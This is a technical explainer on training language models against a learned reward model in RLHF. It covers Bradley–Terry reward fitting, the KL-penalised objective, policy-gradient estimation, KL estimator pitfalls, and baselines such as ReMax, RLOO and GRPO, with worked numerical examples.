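# Training a policy against a learned reward model: methods, costs and trade-offs

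## What is being optimised, and what has to be paid for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a rule, such as whether a reply is helpful or tactful. People compare pairs of answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the usual procedure in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method widely known.

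Suppose someone asks a language model to write a message to a landlord about a broken boiler. The request is the prompt, x, and the text the model returns is the response, y. The model assigns a probability to every possible response and samples one. The policy, π(y | x), is the model in training, viewed as this probability distribution. For the boiler prompt, it might produce a curt demand half the time and a polite message half the time. A response sampled from the policy during training is a rollout. A reward model takes the prompt and one response and returns a number, r(x, y), which should be higher for the message that people would rather send. The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training.

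The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a raw language model on example answers, so that it replies to requests instead of continuing the text. They then collect preference comparisons, each a judgement that one of two responses to a prompt is better, and train the reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the policy by sampling responses, scoring them with the reward model and adjusting the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training InstructGPT took about 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 prompts in the third. The third step needed no new human labels, because the reward model supplied the scores.

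### From comparisons to a score

A comparison records only which response won. To get a number out of it, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can take any value, gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

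If the reward model gives the polite message 1.2 and the curt one 0.2, the gap of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that people will choose the polite message. A gap of 0 means 50%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For one comparison, with y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, the loss is

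loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ),

and training minimises its average over all M comparisons. In the boiler example the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the polite message and 1.31 if the labeller picks the curt one. The reward model itself is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass through the comparisons, to avoid overfitting.

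The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding the same constant to all of those scores does not change the loss, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning on its own, and the loss does not make scores for different prompts comparable. The formula also assumes that each response has one underlying strength, and treats disagreement between labellers as noise around that strength.

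### Reward minus distance

The policy's training objective has two parts:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The first part is the average learned reward over prompts and the policy's own responses to them. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A response the policy produces twenty times as often as the reference policy does has a log ratio of about 3 nats.

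The KL coefficient β sets the price of each nat in units of reward. Let the reference policy split evenly between the two boiler messages, with scores of 1.2 and 0.2 as before:

| Share of polite messages | Average reward | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference policy) | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 73% | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 1.06 |
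| 100% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.13 |

At β = 1, the best policy sends the polite message 73% of the time, and a policy that always sends it does worse than no training. At β = 0.1, the best policy almost always sends it. Doubling every score would have the same effect as halving β, so a value of β that suits one reward model may not suit another.

Developers penalise divergence from the reference policy for two reasons. The reference policy already has abilities they want to keep, and the reward model is only an approximation, so a policy that strays too far can be overoptimised, meaning that the learned reward keeps rising while the quality people would perceive stalls or falls. Some developers use a KL budget, D, the largest divergence they will allow a run to reach. The penalty is optional. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave the standard objective but dropped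 the penalty in their own experiments by setting β to 0.

In the standard set-up, the reward model scores each response as a whole. A 300-token answer (a token is a word or part of one) therefore gets one number, with no indication of which tokens raised or lowered it.

### Why not ask a person each time

A person could in principle supply the reward directly, but the number of rollouts makes this impractical. The runs by Yin and colleagues were small by current standards. Each used 60 rounds of 1,024 responses, or 61,440 rollouts, and took about three hours on eight GPUs with a four-billion-parameter model. A person who spent one minute on each response would need 1,024 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work. Training would also have to wait for the person to score each round, since the policy must learn from one batch before it produces the next.

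In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued for using a learned reward in place of direct human feedback, because reinforcement learning needs so many samples that giving feedback on every one "is usually not practical". They added that keeping the reward model separate from the policy lets developers tell which of the two caused a failure, and lets them substitute a more capable policy later. The approach depends on the assumption that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, though they thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation.

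*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), made the case for learned reward models with experiments on simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. A reward model learned from these choices by the Bradley–Terry loss, adjusted to assume a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the right answer is. The team asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

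On eight robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, using 5,500 comparisons, were uneven. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback did better than training on the true score, because labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Qbert, the policy never got past the first level. The team also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

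Labellers took three to five seconds per comparison, so the experiments with real human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. The longer version of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports Atari runs of 50 million timesteps and clips of 25 timesteps, so 5,500 comparisons of two clips each showed people at most 275,000 timesteps, or 0.55%. Comparing every clip at the same pace would have taken about 800 to 1,400 hours. Christiano and colleagues put the saving at roughly three orders of magnitude, but counted in clips it is a factor of about 180.

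That longer version also contains an early estimate of how the cost divides between computing and labelling. A day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were so close, the team concluded that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Neither figure carries over to language models, where a labeller may have to read two long answers and know the subject. Lambert writes that open research groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million in the period after ChatGPT's release.

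### Which tasks still need a learned reward

For some tasks, a short program can score the response by checking whether a mathematics answer matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The policy is trained in much the same way, with r(x, y) replaced by a check that typically returns 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time, takes almost no compute, and leaves the policy fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward model does. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

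Two recipes published in 2026 use learned rewards for tasks that are hard to check automatically. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with automatically checked training on mathematics, science and code, and ends with RLHF for open-ended quality "where no hard verifier exists". RLHF comes last because its reward is the easiest to game. It raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using a mixture of rules, learned scoring models and language models acting as judges for tasks that include writing, role-play and translation. It reports that the scoring models were efficient and less noisy than the judges, but easier to exploit.

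The boundary between the two is not sharp. On science and engineering questions, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that a model that checks answers did better than a rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average. Another middle way is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that a language model applies one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. DeepSeek went further and gave up conventional scalar reward models for the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The policy itself acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and the company says that this needs only a small set of human annotations. Tasks that are hard to check automatically therefore still need some learned judgement, but it need not come from a Bradley–Terry reward model.

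Yin and colleagues separated the effect of the reward from the effect of the prompts, which most comparisons mix together. They trained copies of one small model with the same optimiser and the same number of prompts. With mathematics prompts and an automatic check, the model scored 79.8% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and won 29.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation. With chat prompts and a reward model, it scored 79.2% and 61.2% on the same tests. Replacing the check with the reward model changed little on the mathematics prompts. On a broader set of questions with known answers, the same change added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and left the mathematics scores within 1.5 points. The check did better on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%). Because the models were small and a language model judged the conversations, the size of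 the gap may not carry over to larger systems or to human judges. The results suggest that a learned reward is close to necessary for conversational quality but optional for much of mathematics and code.

### The separate costs

A training run against a learned reward model has five main costs, which grow with different quantities. G is the number of rollouts sampled per prompt.

| Cost | What it pays for | What makes it grow |
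|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | People's time to read and compare responses | M, and the length and difficulty of the responses |
| Reward-model training | Fitting scores to the M comparisons | M, and the size of the reward model |
| Generating rollouts | G responses to each prompt, written one token at a time | Number of prompts, G, response length, size of the policy |
| Reward-model inference | One score for each rollout | Number and length of rollouts, size of the reward model |
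| Updating the policy | Computing the change in parameters and applying it | Number and length of rollouts, size of the policy |

The KL penalty adds a smaller amount of compute, because calculating the log ratio requires running the reference policy on each rollout too. Some methods also train another model alongside the policy to reduce noise.

A developer pays for labels and reward-model training once for each reward model, which can then be used in many runs, but pays for generation, scoring and updating at every step of every run. More labels make r(x, y) a better guide to what people prefer, while more rollouts and updates push the policy further towards whatever r(x, y) measures. Where an automatic check exists, the developer doesn't need to pay for labels or a reward model, but still pays for rollouts and updates.

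## Estimating the policy gradient from sampled responses

Training changes the policy's parameters, θ, the billions of numbers that determine the probability π(y | x) of every response. The policy gradient is the direction of change in θ that raises expected reward fastest. For one prompt, and leaving the KL penalty aside for now, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y),

where the sum runs over every possible response. An update needs the gradient of this quantity, ∇J, but has only a few sampled responses and their scores to work from.

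### Why ordinary differentiation fails

Most neural-network training relies on automatic differentiation, in which software records each calculation from the parameters to the loss and then applies the chain rule backwards. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that automatic differentiation cannot pass through the sampling step. The policy outputs probabilities, a random draw turns them into tokens, and the reward model receives only the tokens. With the random draw held fixed, a tiny change in θ almost always leaves the boiler message the same word for word, so its score has a derivative of zero. The reward model is itself a neural network, but this doesn't solve the problem, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts.

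The expected reward J is still smooth, because the probabilities change smoothly with θ. With only two possible messages, one could differentiate the sum directly, but a real policy has far too many. *KL for a KL* (Oh, Song et al., 2026) puts the vocabulary of the Qwen3 models at about 150,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^1,500 different responses of 300 tokens.

### The log-derivative identity

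The way round this is to rewrite the gradient as an average over the policy's own responses, which sampling can estimate. Treat the whole response as one action. The reward of a given response does not depend on θ, so

∇J = Σ_y r(x, y) ∇π(y | x).

By the chain rule, ∇log π = ∇π / π, and therefore ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting gives

∇J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ].

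∇J can be estimated by sampling a response from the policy and multiplying its score by the gradient of its log-probability. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true gradient. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

The vector ∇log π(y | x) points in the direction of parameter change that makes response y more likely, and the reward scales this vector. Because the reward is only a multiplier, the same formula works whether the reward comes from a reward model, a program that checks answers or a person.

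Setting the reward to 1 for every response gives a fact that the rest of the derivations need. Probabilities always sum to 1, so

E[ ∇log π(y | x) ] = Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

The same holds for each token, given the tokens before it.

### From responses to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the estimate from one response becomes

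ĝ = r(x, y) · Σ_t s_t, where s_t = ∇log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

and y_<t stands for the tokens before token t. Every token gets the same multiplier, whether it helped or not. Lambert gives the usual implementation in three lines of code: add up the token log-probabilities, multiply by the reward (or an adjusted version of it), and hand the negative of the average to automatic differentiation as a loss.

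When some rewards arrive at particular tokens, token t should be credited only with rewards that arrive at or after it. Earlier rewards were fixed before the policy chose token t, so their products with s_t average to zero and including them only adds noise. Jang (2026) notes in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that the whole-response and per-token estimators are identical when the only reward comes at the end, and that the per-token estimator is less noisy when rewards arrive along the way. According to *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), dropping past rewards roughly halves the reward noise, averaged over the response, if every token's reward is equally variable.

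### Where the KL penalty goes

In RLHF, the KL penalty is the usual token-by-token reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the common arrangement, in which the reward model's score arrives at the end of the response and each token carries its own share of the penalty:

−β · [ log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ].

The software treats the log ratio, log(π/π_ref), like any other reward and does not differentiate it. This gives the correct gradient because differentiating the KL divergence produces two terms, E[ log(π/π_ref) ∇log π ] and E[ ∇log π ]. REINFORCE computes the first when the log ratio is part of the reward, and the second is zero.

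The alternative is to add an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and let automatic differentiation handle it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from DeepSeek, does this. The trouble is that automatic differentiation registers how the formula changes for the tokens already sampled, but misses how θ changes which tokens the policy will sample. How much this matters depends on the formula. Three are in common use, written here with u = π_ref(y_t) / π(y_t):

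| Estimator | Formula | Correct KL on average? | Average gradient in the reward | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log u | Yes | Correct | Zero |
| K2 | ½ (log u)² | No | Wrong | Correct for each token taken alone |
| K3 | u − 1 − log u | Yes | Wrong | That of KL(π_ref ‖ π), token by token |

K3 is popular because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. When the policy sends the polite message 73% of the time and the reference policy sends it 50% of the time, K1 is 0.38 for a polite message and −0.62 for a curt one, while K3 is 0.06 and 0.24. Both average 0.11 nats. But *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) showed that a good estimate of the divergence need not have a good gradient. When used in the loss, K1 applies no penalty and only adds noise. K3 there penalises the divergence with the two policies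 swapped. Even K2 there gives only part of the gradient, because it ignores each token's effect on later tokens.

Swapping the policies has little effect near the reference policy but a large effect far from it. For example, suppose a policy chooses between two answers and a single logit (the log-odds of the first answer) controls the choice. If the reference policy gives the first answer 1% of the time and training has raised this to 50%, the correct KL gradient is 1.15, but K3 in the loss gives 0.49. If training has instead raised it from 50% to 99%, the correct gradient is 0.045, but K3 again gives 0.49. The penalty is therefore too weak when the policy starts giving answers that the reference policy almost never gave, which is the kind of drift a KL penalty is most needed to limit when the reward model is fallible.

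Tang and Munos found the same pattern in training. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and it stayed close to its reference, putting K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar reward for a given KL. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a very different 70-billion-parameter one, the smaller model made little progress with K3 in the loss.

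Shah and colleagues ran the fullest comparison, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, and K1 in the loss was unstable in several runs. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were stable, but K1 in the reward scored higher. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model scored 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on other sciences with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, and the Llama model scored 16% and 4% higher. These runs used an automatic check as the reward, so they did not test how well each version guards against overoptimisation. A larger β generally lowered scores, and on a code task the team got its best result with no penalty.

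Shah and colleagues left out K2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared K1, K2 and K3 in the loss, on models that do not write strictly from left to right, and training was stable only with K2. K2's advantage depends on sampling from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that when the responses come from an older policy, K2's gradient also becomes biased, though generally less than those of K1 and K3.

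DeepSeek has since corrected K3 by multiplying it by the ratio of the current policy's token probability to that of the policy that generated the token (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). When the two policies are the same, the ratio equals 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged, but differentiating it supplies the missing part of each token's gradient. DeepSeek reports that the uncorrected version becomes unstable when the policy samples a token that it now considers far less likely than the reference policy does, because the weight on that token, u, has no upper limit. *What Broke & Why* reports that nearly every GRPO implementation still has the error in late 2026, and advises putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt the correction. For a run against a learned reward model, K1 in the reward is the safer default. K3 can still be plotted, because the error affects only its gradient.

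### How noisy the estimate is

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to use. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, with rewards of 11 and 10, and one logit θ sets the probability p of A, which is currently 0.5. The expected reward is 11p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + p, and the derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the true gradient is 0.25 and training should make A more likely.

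REINFORCE estimates the gradient from one sampled answer at a time. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.5 for A and −p = −0.5 for B. A sample of A therefore gives an estimate of 11 × 0.5 = 5.5, and a sample of B gives 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average is 0.25, which is the true gradient, but each estimate is 5.25 away from it, so the standard deviation is 5.25. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by √n. It takes (5.25 / 0.25)² = 441 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient, and the estimate still has the wrong sign about one time in six.

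This spread is the gradient variance. With many parameters, it is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true gradient, E‖ĝ − ∇J‖².

The variance of the estimate tends to grow with response length. The estimate multiplies the reward by S = Σ_t s_t, which has one random term per token. Each term averages to zero given the tokens before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add. With a roughly constant reward and similar tokens, a response four times as long gives four times the variance and needs four times as many samples for the same precision. Variance can grow faster than this because the reward depends on the tokens and multiplies every term, so the resulting products can be correlated. *COPC* (2026) derives an exact formula that splits the total into a variance for each token and a covariance for each pair of tokens. A 300-token response has 44,850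 pairs, and if they all reinforced each other, variance would grow with the square of the length, which Jang gives as the worst case.

Length is only a rough guide to ‖S‖², however. Li and colleagues estimated ‖S‖² for responses to mathematics problems and found that it varied widely among responses of equal length. Among responses to the same prompt, longer ones tended to have lower values. One reason is that tokens the policy is nearly certain of contribute almost nothing. At the model's output layer, a token chosen with 99% probability over one alternative contributes 0.0002 to the sum, compared with 0.5 for a token chosen at even odds.

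The team also linked high gradient variance to training collapse, in which a model improves for hundreds of steps before its gradients suddenly become much larger and its performance falls sharply.

### Subtracting a constant

Most of the noise in the two-answer example comes from the 10 points that both answers share. Subtracting a constant b from every reward removes it without changing the average, because

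E[ (r − b) ∇log π ] = E[ r ∇log π ] − b · E[ ∇log π ] = ∇J − 0.

The constant b is called a baseline, and r − b is the advantage. The proof requires only that b does not depend on the sampled response. In the per-token form, b may differ from token to token and depend on the prompt and earlier tokens, but not on the token whose gradient it multiplies. KL gradients are also noisy when each token supplies a single log ratio, and Oh and colleagues applied a per-token baseline to them. When training one model to imitate another, they subtracted the average log ratio at each position and matched the accuracy of a calculation over the whole vocabulary, which takes much more compute.

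The best constant is the one that minimises the variance. Since ∇J does not depend on b, minimising the variance is the same as minimising the average squared length of the estimate,

E[ (r − b)² ‖S‖² ] = E[ r² ‖S‖² ] − 2b E[ r ‖S‖² ] + b² E[ ‖S‖² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b* = E[ r ‖S‖² ] / E[ ‖S‖² ].

The constant baseline b* that minimizes the variance is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to responses with large log-probability gradients S. It equals the mean reward when ‖S‖² is uncorrelated with reward, for example when all the gradients have the same length. Using another constant b adds (b − b*)² E[‖S‖²] to the variance, so a small error in the baseline has little effect.

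In the two-answer example both gradients have length 0.5, and b* is the mean reward, 10.5:

| Constant subtracted | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Standard deviation | Samples for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | −5 | 5.25 | 441 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 (exact) |

The third row also applies when there is no baseline and the reward model scores the answers 1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for that model as for one that scores them 11 and 10, so without a baseline the compute needed for a run would depend on an arbitrary offset.

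The mean reward is no longer the best constant to subtract once the policy prefers one answer. At p = 0.9 the true gradient is 0.09 and the mean reward is 10.9, but b* is 10.1, because the rarer answer B has a log-probability gradient nine times as large. Subtracting 10.1 again makes both estimates equal the true gradient. Subtracting the mean leaves a standard deviation of 0.24, so it takes about 7 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient, compared with more than 1,100 with no baseline.

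### Why real cases are less tidy

A constant can remove all the noise here only because there are two answers and one parameter, so every estimate lies on the same line. With more answers, the estimates point in different directions. If a policy has K equally likely answers, each with its own logit, then even with the best constant it takes K − 2 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the gradient, or 98 samples for a hundred answers. Real responses share parameters, so learning from one polite message also makes similar messages more likely, but a good deal of noise remains.

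Giving every token the same advantage also adds noise. If a good message to a landlord contains one tactless sentence, a positive advantage makes that sentence more likely along with the rest, and only other samples can correct this.

The trainer also doesn't know b*, which differs from prompt to prompt and changes as the policy does. Calculating it exactly would also require the norm of a separate gradient for every response, which Li and colleagues consider too much computation to be practical for language models. Practical methods estimate a baseline from other samples or train a critic to predict it. Neither approach helps if the reward model scores all the likely responses almost equally, because the true gradient is then close to zero, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves.

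## Choosing a baseline to reduce the noise

Most methods estimate the policy's current average reward on the prompt and use that as the baseline, rather than computing the variance-minimising constant b*, because a small error in the baseline adds little noise. A critic can learn to predict this average, but the baselines below estimate it without training a second network.

### Four baselines without a critic

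The cheapest baseline is a running mean of every reward so far,

b = (1/S) Σ_s r(x_s, y_s),

where S is the number of responses already scored. It needs no extra samples and is unbiased, because past rewards do not depend on the current response. Its weakness is that every prompt gets the same baseline, while the Bradley–Terry loss leaves each prompt's scores free to sit at a different level. Suppose answers to one prompt score about 5, answers to another score about −1, and the running mean is 2. Each update then makes every sampled answer to the first prompt more likely and every sampled answer to the second less likely, whatever their quality. These pushes cancel over many samples, but in a single batch they are noise. REINFORCE++, a 2025 method, uses the mean of the current batch instead, which has the same weakness.

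ReMax, from 2023, gives each prompt its own baseline,

b(x) = r(x, ŷ),

where ŷ is the greedy response, the one the policy writes when it always picks its most probable next token. The name joins REINFORCE to the argmax operator, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). The baseline is unbiased because the greedy response does not depend on the sampled one. It costs one extra generation and one extra score per prompt, and the policy does not train on the extra response.

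REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples G responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

b_i = (1/(G − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} r_j.

This is also unbiased, since the other responses are independent of response i. It needs at least two generations per prompt, but the policy trains on all of them. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) describes ReMax and RLOO as very similar, and with G = 2 they need the same compute for generation and scoring. RLOO makes better use of that compute. If reward is roughly unrelated to the log-probability gradient S, the average squared length of the ReMax estimate is (σ² + δ²) E[‖S‖²], where σ² is the variance of the prompt's rewards and δ is the gap between the greedy score and their mean. For RLOO with two responses it is σ² E[‖S‖²], so ReMax can at best match RLOO, when δ = 0.

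GRPO uses the mean of the whole group, r̄, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, σ_G:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ_G.

GRPO needs as many samples as RLOO. Its baseline r̄ includes each response's own reward, which breaks the condition for an unbiased baseline, but the effect is small. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that r_i − r̄ equals the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G. Every advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the update still has the right direction on average, and a larger learning rate can make up for the smaller advantages. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops this division and is in practice RLOO.

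This assumes that the responses come from the current policy. When they come from a slightly older one, trainers multiply each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old, and usually clip extreme ratios to limit the noise. After clipping, the weighted log-probability gradients no longer average to zero, so subtracting a baseline changes the average gradient. Han and Hu show that the group mean generally introduces bias if the trainer clips ratios token by token. Their remedy, score centering, also subtracts the average of the weighted gradient. The group mean is enough when the trainer uses a single ratio for the whole response.

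### A group of four responses

Suppose the policy writes four messages to the landlord and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. Suppose also that the running mean over all prompts is 0 and that the greedy message scores 4. The advantages are:

| Method | Baseline | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| ReMax | 4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
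| RLOO | 3.67, 3.33, 3, 2 | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| Group mean, no division | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 3, then divide by 1.87 | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |

The message that scores 6 has an RLOO advantage of 4, because the other three average 2. With the running mean as the baseline, all four messages become more likely, including the worst.

GRPO's standard deviation here is √((4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/4) = 1.87. This is the population formula, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses in its sample code. Dividing by G − 1 instead gives a standard deviation of 2.16 and advantages of −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. A more harmful mistake, which the textbook lists among common bugs, is normalising along the wrong dimension, which mixes scores from different prompts and loses the comparison within the group.

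### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

Multiplying every score by ten multiplies the RLOO advantages by ten but leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged. GRPO's behaviour is convenient with a learned reward model, whose scale is partly arbitrary, because the same learning rate then suits many reward models.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, σ_G, discards the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.05 give the same GRPO advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first set implies a 51% chance that people prefer the best response to the worst, and the second implies 99%. When the reward model barely separates the responses, the division therefore magnifies differences that may be mostly error. If the KL penalty is in the loss, the division also changes the penalty per nat from β to βσ_G in units of reward, so the penalty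 for drifting is weakest on the prompts where the scores are least informative.

Most analysis of the division concerns pass-or-fail rewards. If the policy passes with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero for very easy and very hard prompts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that GRPO's update for one prompt is

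σ_G · (s̄₊ − s̄₋),

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average log-probability gradients of the passing and failing responses. Without the division, the factor is σ_G². For very large groups, dividing amounts to maximising 2 arcsin √p instead of p, which rewards a gain from 1% to 2% much more than a gain from 50% to 51%.

Real groups are small, and that weakens the effect. The table applies Bay and Yearick's formulas to the simplest case, one logit per prompt, and gives the average size of a prompt's update relative to a prompt with even odds:

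| Chance of passing | No division | Division, G = 8 | Division, very large G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

At G = 8, most groups from a prompt with a 5% pass rate contain no passing response. Their standard deviation is zero, so they contribute nothing to the gradient, with or without dividing by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would have zero standard deviation on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates. On the same problems, the division raised the share of the gradient coming from extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7% in the large-group limit. A reward model rarely gives exact ties, so its groups rarely have zero standard deviation.

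Critics mainly object that nobody deliberately chose this reweighting. It makes training depend on prompt difficulty in a way that the stated objective does not, and it gives very easy prompts as much extra weight as very hard ones. The extra weight on hard prompts may be useful, though. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled.

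Dividing by the standard deviation does more damage when outcomes are partly random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that this division causes GRPO to make models overconfident when they forecast uncertain events. Suppose forecasts are scored by squared error, an event has a 70% chance, and the policy's forecasts cluster near 70%. The forecasts' scores differ less when the event happens than when it doesn't, so training should push the forecast up gently in the first case and down harder in the second. The harder downward pushes would then balance the more frequent upward ones. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both pushes equally strong, so the upward pushes outweigh the downward ones and the forecast drifts towards 100%.

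The division also doesn't remove the errors of a small group; it only rescales them. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that among groups containing both passes and failures, the group mean overstates the success rate on hard prompts. With a true success rate of p = 0.1 and G = 8 responses per group, such groups average 18% passes, so each passing response gets too small an advantage. RLOO remains unbiased over all groups, including those where every response passes or every response fails.

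When training against a learned reward model, it is safer to subtract the mean without dividing by each group's standard deviation. If the scale of the scores is awkward, a developer can divide them all by one constant measured over many prompts, which does not change the prompts' relative weights.

### The case for RLOO in 2024, and later comparisons

In early 2024 the standard algorithm for RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a critic alongside the policy. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (*Back to Basics*, 2024) argued that PPO is unnecessary for language models. They reasoned that a fine-tuned model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so gradient noise is less of a problem than in robotics or games, where training starts from a random policy.

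They trained Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, on TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on HH. GPT-4 then compared the results with reference answers, and the methods won these percentages of comparisons:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
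| REINFORCE with a running mean | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, G = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, G = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The largest gap is weak evidence about critics in general, because PPO's Llama policy wrote replies on HH averaging 16.5 tokens, against 61 for RLOO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. The comparison with the running mean is more useful. RLOO's win rate averaged 61.3% over the three columns with two responses and 61.9% with four, against 54.6% for the running mean, so nearly all of the gain came with the second response. Some of that gain may come from the additional data rather than the better baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues used no human judges and did not study overoptimisation.

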